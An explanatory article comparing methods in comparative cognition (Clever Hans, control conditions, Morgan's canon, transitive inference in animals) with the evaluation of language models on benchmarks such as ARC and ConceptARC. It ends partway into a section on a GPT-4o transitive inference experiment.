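# Animal Intelligence, Machine Intelligence and the Measurement of AI Capability

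## What is compared when animals, people and AI systems are called intelligent

Comparative cognition is the experimental study of learning, memory and reasoning across species. Animals cannot report how they solved a problem, so researchers typically infer mental processes from behavior, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The experiments began as a reaction against anecdotes. In 1882 George Romanes gathered stories about many species and concluded that nearly all of them are capable of intelligent thought. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike rejected such evidence in 1898 and ran systematic tests, which supported his view that animals learn by trial and error.

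Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) now have much the same job. A language model is an AI system that has learned to predict text and, usually after more training, to follow instructions, reason and use software tools. Researchers increasingly give these models psychological tests. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) warn in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that tests built for people can lead researchers to credit a machine with an ability it lacks or overlook one it has. Unlike a crow, a language model will also give a fluent account of its own reasoning when asked, but that account is also behaviour and needs the same checking as the rest.

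### Working terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* adopts the psychologist Sara Shettleworth's broad description of cognition as the mechanisms by which an animal takes in, processes, stores and acts on information from its surroundings. The description does not mention brains, and some researchers have applied the term "cognition" to plants, bacteria and slime moulds. Definitions differ on what else cognition requires, but Voudouris and colleagues find that most include mechanisms such as learning, memory and decision-making that produce flexible, adaptive behaviour, a description adequate for most purposes.

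Intelligence is hard to define, but *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives a workable definition of it as being able to reach many different goals, in many different environments, by using information. On this definition, intelligence comes in degrees, and no finite being has all of it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned a similar idea into a formal measure, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites them for seeking a definition that could fit very un-human systems. AI evaluators tend to use the more modest word "capability", which means what a system can do under suitable conditions, as distinct from what it did on one test.

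Intelligence has no settled definition. *What is intelligent life?*, by the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, explains why: people applied the word to a mix of traits that were acquired at different times and helped our ancestors survive. These traits occur together in humans, so someone who speaks a complex language can almost certainly also plan, because speech shows that the speaker is human and humans plan. We can't similarly infer that a sea otter can count because it uses a tool. Desmond and Haslam conclude that intelligence is in the eye of the beholder, which is more than their argument needs. Even if people invented the grouping, the separate skills in it can be real, and researchers can measure them one at a time.

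*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) reports a workshop at which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it a fallacy to describe intelligence "purely", without the goals, biases and limits of the particular agent. Human learning relies on curiosity, on watching where other people look, and on the wish to cooperate and imitate. Without these, it is unclear how much would be left to define. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition does not entirely avoid this problem, because someone still has to choose which goals and environments count.

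### Where the abilities come from

An animal's abilities come from evolution, development and experience. Western scrub jays hide food in many places and recover it later. In experiments, they remember what they hid, where and when, and they stop searching for worms that have had time to go bad. This memory is useful to a bird whose food supply rises and falls. Cuttlefish face a similar foraging problem and also appear to remember what they ate, where and when, although their lineage split from that of vertebrates more than 550 million years ago. If the abilities really match, they may well have evolved separately. Animals can also learn a good deal within one lifetime. In the early twentieth century, blue tits began opening milk bottles, and the behaviour spread partly because inexperienced birds copied skilled ones. Captive great apes learn to point, which wild apes of the same species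 do not seem to do, so a result for "the chimpanzee" depends partly on which chimpanzees were tested.

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a numerical reward defined by its designer, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. The idea comes from animal psychology. Thorndike put cats in puzzle boxes, where each cat tried one thing after another until something happened to open the door. Over many trials, the successful movements became more frequent and the useless ones dropped out, a pattern now known as Thorndike's law of effect.

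AI researchers made the principle precise. In temporal-difference learning, one of the standard methods, the agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward it can expect from each state s, and corrects it after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, s′ is the next state, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, and α sets the size of each correction. The bracket is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it got. Ivan Pavlov's dogs, for example, heard a bell before each meal. At first the error is large when the food arrives. Over repeated trials the estimates rise for the moments just before the food, then for earlier moments, until the bell itself has a high value. If the bell then rings and no food comes, the error is negative and the value falls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy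 notes that this model, whose tools were inspired by animal research, now explains a wide range of results from conditioning experiments on animals.

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler argued in 1925 that trial and error could not fully explain how chimpanzees solved problems involving tools and space, and that they also needed insight. AI has a rough counterpart in Monte Carlo tree search, a technique in which a program simulates sequences of moves before it acts. The philosopher Marta Halina has used it to model part of what an animal might be doing when it works out a solution in its head.

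A language model first learns to predict text. It begins as a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. Training software presents a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. After very many repetitions the model predicts well, and a system that has picked up something about proofs or recipes can more easily predict their next lines. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which applies Thorndike's principle using rewards from human ratings or automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs.

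A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model handles as a single unit. Common strings of characters tend to become one token, so "100" may be a single symbol with no visible digits. A prompt is the text, including any instructions and examples, that a person or program gives the model to respond to. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, prompt and reply together, that the model can take into account at once.

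In ordinary use, a model's parameters stay fixed, and anything it learns during a test exists only in the context window unless other software saves it. An evaluator can therefore restart a model from the same state a thousand times, but can't do this with a jay, which retains what it learned in earlier trials.

### One ladder, or a space with many directions

With origins this different, a single scale for all the results would be convenient. People have long arranged animals in a line with humans at the far end. The practice goes back to Aristotle's *scala naturae*, the scale of nature, and persisted after Darwin. In the 1960s, comparative psychologists were still writing about fish, turtles and pigeons as steps on one ascent. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized the practice in 1969.

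Their objection is that living species are not one another's ancestors (Dewey, 2007). Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived six to eight million years ago, and both lineages have been changing ever since, so a chimpanzee is not an earlier stage of human evolution. Evolution gives no reason to expect mental abilities to rise smoothly from rat to cat to monkey to human.

The ladder has had defenders, including Greenberg, who argued in a reply to Campbell and Hodos that evolution does show a trend towards complexity and that a modified scale is still useful. That scale was the "integrative levels" on which the psychologist T. C. Schneirla built his theories. Such a scale might help to organise theory, but it is much less useful for predicting who will do better on a given task, as some seed-hiding birds in Arizona illustrate.

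Clark's nutcracker lives high on the San Francisco Peaks, where winters are harsh. It can carry up to 95 pine seeds in a pouch under its tongue, and it relies heavily on the seeds it buries. The western scrub jay lives in milder woodland at the base of the mountain and relies on buried seeds less. As this difference would suggest, Balda and Kamil report in *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition* that nutcrackers, along with pinyon jays, have more accurate spatial memory than scrub jays. Their evidence includes tests of how well the birds recover buried seeds and how well they remember which places in a radial maze hold food. But in *A comparison of four corvid species*, Gould-Beierle (2000) found that scrub jays did better than nutcrackers in another radial maze, where some of the locations to remember changed from trial to trial and others stayed the same.

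So two related birds ranked in opposite orders on tests of what looks like one ability. This makes "which bird has the better spatial memory?" a poor question unless the task is specified. The reversal does not refute Greenberg, since Schneirla's levels are so broad that both birds would presumably be on the same one.

Averaging scores across tasks does not settle which subject is more intelligent, because the order can depend on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nutcracker scores 9 on seed recovery and 5 on the second maze, while a scrub jay scores 6 and 7. With equal weights, the nutcracker wins by 7 to 6.5. If the maze counts double, the jay wins by about 6.7 to 6.3. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same argument about the familiar picture of AI progress, which runs from narrow systems up to human level and on to superintelligence. They argue that for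 any formula that reduces a system's many abilities to one number, there is another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different number. If one subject does at least as well as another on every task, however, no choice of weights can reverse their order. Successive versions of one model may come close to meeting that condition, but a language model and a jay seem very unlikely to.

The main alternative to the ladder comes from the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman, in "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984). Sloman wanted to stop searching for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He expected a space with many internal divisions and "not two but many extremes" (quoted in Ball, *The Book of Minds*, 2022). Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, summarises the programme as surveying what different minds can do, then studying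 which virtual machines (roughly, running programs) could explain the findings. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in the space extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build.

Yampolskiy proves that the space of possible minds is infinite by taking a mind with a favourite number N, copying it, changing the number to N + 1, and repeating. The proof works only because it counts a trivial difference as a new mind, and it doesn't show how the space is organised. A more useful description of the space, which Yampolskiy quotes from Ivan Havel, assigns an axis to every conceivable ability, so that each animal or machine is a point with many coordinates. The nutcracker and the scrub jay are then at different points, and neither has to rank above the other.

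However, the axes are human choices. *Xeno-Interpretability* raises the possibility that another intelligence could organise what it knows using different distinctions from ours. An axis with a label like "planning" might then correspond to little inside that intelligence. Although this is only a possibility, it is a reason to treat the labels as provisional. Ball judged that the mapping had barely begun in 2022.

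### From a test to a prediction

Placing a subject in such a space requires knowing its competence, which is psychologists' term for underlying ability. A test shows only its performance, which is what it did on that occasion. A woman who knows long division might take an arithmetic exam with a high fever and get half the answers wrong, although her competence is the same as it was the day before. A man who cannot divide might get full marks on the same exam because the examiner has reused last year's paper and he has memorised the answers.

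The primate researchers Michael Tomasello and Josep Call observed in 2008 that very different cognitive mechanisms can produce exactly the same behaviour. A teacher who knows her students would not be fooled by this for long, but someone testing an unfamiliar subject has much less to go on, and the mistakes can last. In the early 1900s, many people believed that the horse Clever Hans could do sums, when he was responding to cues that his owner unknowingly gave.

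Most claims about intelligence depend on inferring an ability from behaviour on a test, then using that ability to predict behaviour in new situations. When a scrub jay passes over the places where it hid worms that have since gone bad, researchers conclude that it remembers what it hid, where and when. If they are right, the jay should also cope with a new food that spoils at a different rate, once it has learned the rate. The conclusion about memory could be wrong, because the bird might be following a simpler rule that fits the experiment. Even if the conclusion is right, predictions about other tasks could fail, because the memory might work for little besides hidden food.

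The same steps matter more with AI, because people want to know how a system will do on work it hasn't been tested on. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests. When a person does that, the score may support some guesses about what else the person can do, because the abilities these tests measure perhaps correlate with others in humans (critics of IQ testing dispute how far). Those correlations come from people, so evaluators have to test language models to find out whether the same abilities go together in them.

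## Control experiments: when a right answer has a simpler explanation

Clever Hans was a horse that answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music. Some observers assumed that his trainer was secretly giving him the answers, but Hans could perform when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025.

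The trainer's absence ruled out a trick by the trainer, but the questioner could still have been helping Hans. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested this by using questioners who did not know the answer and, separately, by hiding the questioner's face from the horse. Hans failed in both conditions. In 1907 Pfungst concluded that the horse was watching people's faces for slight, involuntary signs that it was time to stop tapping. Even when Pfungst tried to suppress his own signs, Hans could read them.

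### How a control condition works

A control condition is a version of a test that rules out another explanation of success or failure. To design one, a researcher lists possible explanations for the success, then looks for a change to the test that would affect the score under one explanation but not another. For example, using a questioner who doesn't know the answer to a sum should lower the score of a horse that reads faces but not of a horse that can add. The researcher then makes only that change and compares the scores.

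Probability shows why this works better than collecting more successes. The odds between two explanations change with each result as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(result | the horse adds) / P(result | the horse reads faces)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a horse that can add is right 90% of the time whoever asks, while a horse that reads faces is right 90% of the time when the questioner knows the answer and 10% of the time when the questioner doesn't. When the questioner knows the answer, each right answer multiplies the odds that the horse is adding by 0.9/0.9, or 1, so even a thousand right answers don't change the odds. When the questioner doesn't know, each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If the odds start out even, three wrong answers in a row bring them to 729 to 1 in favour of face-reading.

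The difficult part is thinking of the other explanations. In Farrer's 1967 study of chimpanzee memory, a chimpanzee saw a picture, waited briefly, and earned food by choosing the same picture from several. The animals soon scored above 90%. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) recount the study in *Position*, which urges evaluators of language models to borrow methods from animal research. Further control conditions revealed that the chimpanzees had learned 17 separate discriminations, each specifying what to choose in one situation, rather than looking for the match as a person would. Memorising gives the same score as matching until a new picture appears, and then only matching works.

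The number of pictures can affect which strategy an animal adopts. Bodily and colleagues found in 2008 that pigeons on a similar task memorised the answers with 24 pictures but switched to a general rule with larger sets of up to 768. The task was otherwise the same, so an experimenter who had used only the small set might have concluded that pigeons cannot learn the rule.

A control for one explanation can introduce another. Brannon and Terrace tested whether macaque monkeys could respond to the number of items in a picture. If all the items are the same size, a picture with more items also has more ink, so a monkey could succeed by comparing the amount of ink. The researchers therefore kept the total area constant. But this made the items smaller when there were more of them, so a monkey could succeed by comparing item size. In another set of pictures, they varied the sizes almost at random.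 By the time they published in 2000, they had used seven sets, each dealing with a different way to succeed without any sense of number. A monkey might still have used a method nobody had thought of, but a critic would now have to say what that method was.

### Morgan's canon and its critics

Sometimes two explanations fit the results even with controls. Many researchers then apply Morgan's canon, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's principle that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. In practice the lower explanation is usually associative learning, the kind that Thorndike's cats and Pavlov's dogs displayed. In terms of the odds above, researchers who apply the canon give the lower explanation higher odds before they see any results.

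It is not always clear which explanation to favour by default. Farrer's chimpanzees could have been using one matching rule or 17 memorised ones. Matching takes fewer rules, but it requires a general idea of sameness, which memorising does not. The chimpanzees had memorised the rules, so favouring the explanation with fewer rules would have led to the wrong conclusion.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that a simpler explanation deserves preference only where background knowledge makes it more plausible in the particular inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his objection and that of Simon Fitzpatrick, who rejects Morgan's canon as a "blanket bias" towards explanations that appeal to lower mental processes. Although the canon helps researchers avoid crediting an animal with abilities it lacks, they can still miss abilities it has.

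Cameron Buckner objects that humans have an inflated sense of their own abilities and then use it as the standard for other animals, which biases the comparison. He calls this "anthropofabulation". A monkey that relies on habit and rough cues looks unintelligent beside an imaginary human who never does. Sara Shettleworth, who is much more wary of attributing human-like abilities to animals, also thinks that simple and unconscious processes explain more human behaviour than people expect. The practical remedy is to give people the same test with the same controls.

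The canon has a better defence than simplicity. Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich point out that Morgan himself rejected simplicity as a way of choosing between explanations. He defended the canon by arguing that higher faculties evolve from lower ones, so they should be rarer in nature. This is the kind of background knowledge that Sober asks for. But Irina Mikhalevich thinks a related argument is circular. If researchers record associative learning whenever both explanations fit, associative learning will look more common than it is, and its apparent frequency will then seem to justify the practice.

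Morgan's evolutionary argument doesn't apply to language models, because they did not descend from simpler animals. We have to base the starting odds of a simpler explanation on facts about the model's training instead. Memory is a plausible explanation for a right answer if the puzzle was on the internet for two years before the model was trained, but a much less likely one if someone wrote the puzzle last week.

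### Apes and language

Animal researchers have also dealt with subjects that seemed to talk. In the 1970s Herbert Terrace, who later worked with Brannon on the monkey experiments, led a project that taught signs from American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim. Nim learned over a hundred signs and often strung them together, and for a time Terrace believed these strings were simple sentences. He changed his mind after studying videotapes of the sessions and seeing that Nim's teachers had often made the same signs just before Nim did. Nim's longer strings also added little except repetition. The longest, of 16 signs, was mostly "give", "orange", "me" and "eat" in various orders. In 1979 Terrace and colleagues argued in *Science* that Nim's signing did not show that an ape could create a sentence.

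The main reply came from Sue Savage-Rumbaugh's work with Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to use a keyboard of symbols while researchers were trying to teach it to his adoptive mother. In a 1993 study, her team tested his understanding of 660 spoken English requests, many of them too unusual for him to rely on habit. For much of the test the speaker stayed out of sight, so that Kanzi could not respond to visual cues as Clever Hans had. He carried out about 72% of the requests correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl.

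Kanzi's result is much harder to explain by cues than Nim's signing was. It is weaker as evidence of grammar, because someone who knows the words "ball" and "refrigerator" can often guess what to do with them without using word order. It also concerns understanding sentences, whereas Terrace's paper was about producing them, so both could be right.

Terrace's method applies to language models, although his complaint about missing sentence structure doesn't, since they routinely write grammatical sentences. He checked what the teacher had signed immediately before Nim, and an evaluator can check whether the wording of a prompt gives the answer away. The evaluator can also look for the answer in the text the model was trained on.

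### Right answers from language models

Evaluators usually test AI systems on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing them. Mitchell lists several reasons why a high score can mislead. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Even if the exact question wasn't there, the model may piece together an answer from similar ones. Or it may use a shortcut, a pattern that happens to go with the right answers in that benchmark but has little to do with the ability under test. Clever Hans used the questioner's face as a shortcut. Contamination is harder to deal with in AI evaluations than in pigeon experiments, because an experimenter generally knows which pictures a pigeon has seen, while outside evaluators often don't know what was in a model's training data.

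Mitchell proposes six principles, drawn from research on animals and infants:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in the subject.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls for other strategies that could produce the behaviour.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the success holds up.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
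6. Analyse failures, and accept negative results.

She calls the principle about controls perhaps the most important, and says that AI evaluators largely ignore it.

Mitchell and Martha Lewis followed the advice about varying test items when they re-examined a 2023 claim that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogy. In one kind of problem, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to make the same change to pqrs. Lewis and Mitchell wrote versions with an invented alphabet, in which some letters had swapped places or symbols replaced letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generation models in the study did substantially worse.

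*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that solved a puzzle had found the right rule. In puzzles based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The study used ConceptARC, an easier set of 480 puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had to produce each new grid and state the rule in words. The researchers classified each rule as intended, unintended (it fitted the examples but missed the concept), or wrong.

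In one puzzle, the correct rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. The models received the grids as digits, with a different, arbitrarily chosen digit for each colour. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties using the colours' digits, and remove the first two. This rule worked on the examples but then led to the wrong grid.

The table gives the results for the digit version, with a medium reasoning budget and access to Python. The four columns on the right cover only correct grids. The human figures come from an earlier experiment in which people saw the puzzles as pictures.

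| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Mitchell sums this up as about 70% intended rules for the models and about 90% for people. The exact figure for people is 91.1%, which leaves out the 18.8% of their rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the figure for people would be 74.0%, about level with o3 and Gemini and below Claude. That seems unlikely, given how rarely the clear rules went wrong, but it makes the gap less certain than it looks from the rounded figures. The difference in format also matters, because people shown digits instead might have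 noticed patterns in them too, and the team did not test this.

A stated rule also may not show how the model got its answer. In over 90% of the cases the team examined, the grid matched the rule, whether or not the grid was correct. A model could produce this match by finding the grid some other way and then describing it. Errors like Gemini's are better evidence, because a wrong grid that follows from a peculiar rule is hard to explain unless the model used something like that rule.

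The team also ran a small control like Pfungst's. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@", which should make no difference to a solver that has grasped the rule. On the public evaluation puzzles of the original ARC, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles had overfitted the model to the usual digits. But strings of unusual symbols might just be harder for a model to read. Keeping the digits but shuffling which colour each one stands for would help to separate the two explanations. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the puzzles with the symbols, so familiarity with the digits can't be the whole reason for its success.

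### Newer models

Models have since nearly saturated the original ARC. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 on its 400 public training puzzles, mostly with low reasoning effort. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the puzzle's rule, tell valid examples of it from invalid ones, make a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%.

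Much of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model that passes each of five tests 85% of the time, independently, will pass all five only 44% of the time. To see what the variety of tests added, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different tests, compared with 20.2% when given the same test five times. Without the test of making new examples, the difference almost disappeared (15.0% against 14.4%). So many of GPT-5.4's failures on these puzzles look like ordinary unreliability, which is still a defect, but a different one from never having understood the rule.

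The researchers also wrote 50 new puzzles by hand, and the models passed all five tests on between 1% and 8% of them. These puzzles were probably harder than the public ones, so the drop does not show how much the models' earlier results depended on familiarity with the public puzzles. The team also did not give people the five tests. A person who solves a puzzle might well get one of five follow-up questions about it wrong, and Buckner's objection is a reason to find out how often that happens before treating such mistakes as peculiar to machines.

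Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested for contamination more directly. They wrote a program that generates puzzles about the ConceptARC concepts and used it to make 1,600 new ones. Eight open-weight models (models with published parameters) averaged 54.39% on the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023, and 31.18% on the new ones. Contamination could explain the difference, but the new puzzles may also be harder. In the new counting puzzles, for example, the solver has to draw the count as coloured stripes over the original grid, whereas the answer to the old ones was usually a separate bar. The models ranked in much the same order on both sets, so if contamination raised the old scores, it seems to have raised them fairly evenly across models.

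Testing each new puzzle on ten grids gave a clearer result. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93.21% of puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%. Using a single test grid would have made the model look much more dependable than it was.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a very small model from scratch on the new puzzles. It solved all ten test grids on 2% of the puzzles when given three examples of each, and on 58.3% when given 24. Like the pigeons, it may have learned something narrower than the rule when it had few examples, although the researchers offer this only as a possible explanation. Neither of these 2026 studies scored rules that models stated in words, so the comparison of 70% with 90% still covers only three models from 2025.

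### Replication

Mitchell uses a dispute about infants to illustrate how psychologists check each other's work. In 2007 J. K. Hamlin and colleagues showed babies a play with wooden shapes. A circle tried to climb a hill and kept sliding down. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it back to the bottom. The babies could then reach for either the triangle or the square, and nearly all chose the triangle. The researchers concluded that infants as young as six months prefer those who help others. They had run controls for simpler explanations, such as a preference for upward movement.

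In 2012 Scarf and colleagues noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill in the helper scene but not in the hinderer scene, a difference the controls had missed. When they varied which scene had the bounce, the infants' choices changed with it, and when both scenes had a bounce, the choices split evenly. Hamlin replied in 2015 with experiments suggesting that Scarf's scenes differed from the originals in subtle ways that might have hidden the circle's goal from the infants. In 2024 a third group published a repeat of the original study with many more infants in 37 laboratories, and found no significant difference between how often infants chose the helper and the hinderer.

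It took 17 years to get that far, and animal research is no quicker or tidier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a survey of 210 researchers in comparative cognition. About 90% agreed that replications are important, and 79% disagreed that the field does enough of them. Failed replications are also hard to interpret, because the original researchers can often point to some difference in the set-up, as Hamlin did. Some negative results go unpublished. The median respondent expected to publish 80% of their studies, and 29 respondents gave negative or uninteresting results as a reason for not publishing.

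Still, Mitchell thinks AI research is worse. Most of it appears at conferences, where she says reviewers look down on attempts to repeat or extend earlier work as "incremental" and "lacking novelty". She adds that people tell sceptical researchers not to bother publishing negative results because AI is improving so fast.

The reply about speed is partly right. The ConceptARC study covers three models that their developers have since replaced, so its percentages are a poor guide to how a 2026 model would perform. If a replication took 17 years, the model would be long out of use. But the controls remain useful after the results are out of date. Swapping ten digits for ten symbols takes a few lines of code, and an evaluator can do it with a new model on the day it is released. The evaluator can also give two models exactly the same puzzles, which leaves less room to blame a failed replication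 on a change in the set-up.

Rapid replication is therefore possible, but the work on ConceptARC does not yet have much of the independence seen in the infant dispute. Beger and Yi co-wrote the original study and both follow-ups. Other groups could repeat the work fairly easily, since all three teams have released their data or code. However, future models may train on the published puzzles, which is a good reason to release a program that can generate new ones, as Mondorf and colleagues' program can.

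## A worked case: transitive inference in animals and language models

If Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cath, then Ann is taller than Cath. Psychologists call this transitive inference, which means working out how two things compare from how each compares with a third. Researchers have tested for it in children, monkeys, birds, insects and language models, so we can follow one ability from the first experiments to the latest.

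### The n-term task

Experimenters can't tell a pigeon that A is bigger than B, so they teach the order with food. With five pictures, A to E, each training trial shows the bird two neighbours in the series and rewards it only for picking the earlier one: A over B, B over C, C over D, or D over E. Once the bird does this reliably, the experimenter shows it two pictures it has never seen together. This procedure is called the n-term task, where n is the number of items. Bryant and Trabasso used the same kind of training with children in 1971, with coloured rods of different lengths. The review *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* recounts that children aged four to six succeeded, although an earlier view held that the ability develops at about seven.

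The key test is B against D. A always earns food and E never does, so a bird could choose A over C for that reason alone. B and D each earn food when paired with one neighbour but not the other, so neither has this advantage. A series needs at least five items to contain such a pair, since every new pair in a four-item series includes an end item.

Test pairs that include an end item can be misleading. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on neighbouring pairs. Some of these networks showed no transitive inference on new pairs from the middle of the series, yet beat chance on pairs such as A and C, where they only had to recognise an end item.

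### Results in animals

In the first animal study, in 1977, McGonigle and Chalmers trained squirrel monkeys on a five-item series and then tested them on all ten possible pairs. The monkeys did about as well on the new pairs as four-year-old children, according to *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, which counts reports of some form of the ability in at least 20 species. Pigeons also choose B over D, and in 2019 Tibbetts and colleagues reported transitive inference in paper wasps. The ability would be useful to animals that live in groups, because they could judge a stranger's rank without fighting it.

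Animals usually do better when the two items are further apart in the series, so B against F is easier than B against D. This is the symbolic distance effect, and people show it too. *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* tested four hens on three new pairs. All four beat chance on B against E, two did on B against D, and one did on C against E.

The effect suggests that the animals are not working step by step through the pairs they learned. A hen that did so would need more steps to get from B to E than from B to D, with more chances to go wrong, but the hens found the longer comparison easier.

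### How learned values can produce the choice

Because so many species pass, some researchers suspect a simple mechanism. Lorenzo von Fersen and colleagues proposed one in a 1991 study of pigeons. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* summarises their value transfer theory, in which an item gains value directly when choosing it brings food, and the worse item in a pair also gains some value from the better one, in proportion to the better item's value.

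To see how this works, suppose that A has a value of 1, that each middle item has a direct value of 0.5 because it is the right choice in half its pairs, and that 30% of the better partner's value transfers (the 30% is invented). Then:

B = 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.80

C = 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.74

D = 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.722

B's value is 0.078 higher than D's, so a bird that simply picks the item with the higher value passes the test. B gains value from appearing with A, which is always rewarded.

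The same calculation fits the hens' results. In a six-item series, E's value is about 0.717. B's value is 0.083 higher than E's and 0.078 higher than D's, while C's is only 0.023 higher than E's. The hens found B versus E easiest, then B versus D, then C versus E, although with four birds the match could be due to chance.

Whatever the exact formula, any learner that gives each item a single number and picks the higher one must choose B over D if it already chooses B over C and C over D, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. If the numbers are a little noisy, the distance effect follows, since the learner will more easily confuse two close values. A researcher who follows Morgan's canon would therefore prefer this explanation until an experiment produced evidence against it.

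### Values or an ordered list?

Alternatively, the animal might mentally arrange the items along a line, where close neighbours are easy to confuse. This also predicts that the animal will choose B over D, and that it will choose more accurately when the items are farther apart in the order. An experiment can separate the two accounts by changing how much food an item earns without changing its place in the order.

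In *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-*, Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues (2018) took pigeons that already preferred B to D and gave them extra training on C against D alone. The extra food should raise the value of C, and some of that value should pass to D. If C's direct value rises to 1, its total becomes 1.24 and D's becomes 0.872, which is more than B's 0.80. But the pigeons still preferred B.

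This counts against value transfer, but not decisively. A pigeon that picked D during the extra training got no reward, which would lower D's direct value. A drop from 0.5 to 0.42 would be enough to give B the higher value again.

The hen study also checked whether a hen might have avoided an item because she had often chosen it by mistake and so been rewarded for it less often. For three of the four hens, performance on the new pairs did not depend on how often choosing each item had been rewarded. This makes it less likely that those three relied on direct value alone, but they could still have used value that an item had gained from the one it was paired with.

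In *Individual differences could explain the failure in transitive inference formation in pigeons* (2023), Camarena's team trained pigeons on pairs in which choosing the better item produced food 80% of the time and choosing the worse one 20%. The pigeons failed to form the inference. Value transfer predicts difficulty because A's value falls to 0.8 and B's lead over D shrinks from 0.078 to about 0.023. But unreliable feedback would also make an ordered list harder to learn, so this failure does little to distinguish the two accounts.

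Pigeons may not all solve the task the same way, so each account may be right about some birds. Drake University's *relational learning* page reports that damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, impaired transitive choices only in pigeons that had not been relying on reward values.

### When distance makes the problem harder

People can also work through the comparisons one at a time, which neither account describes. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, tested 40 people both from memory and with the pairs in view. The participants first learned one order of seven pictures through 100 trials with feedback. Tested from memory, they were more accurate on distant pairs, and their typical answer took between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds whatever the distance. They then saw new pictures with all the neighbouring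 pairs on the screen. This time they were less accurate on distant pairs, and the typical time rose from about 5 seconds for neighbours to about 15 for the two ends.

So the distance effect reverses when people chain the comparisons. Participants varied a good deal around these averages. Only 22 of the 40 had accuracy slopes in both expected directions, but nearly all took longer over distant pairs when the pictures were new.

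Russin and colleagues know of no non-human animal that has shown the reversal. The design of the standard n-term task weakens this as evidence against step-by-step reasoning in animals, because the animals learn one order over many trials, and people who learn that way also show the ordinary effect.

### The GPT-4o experiment

In *Position*, Rane and colleagues used a transitive inference task to try out five principles from animal research on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since superseded. Three of the principles match ones on Mitchell's list: using controls, varying the materials and studying failures. The other two are separating claims about behaviour from claims about mechanism, and adapting the test to the subject while noting its limits.

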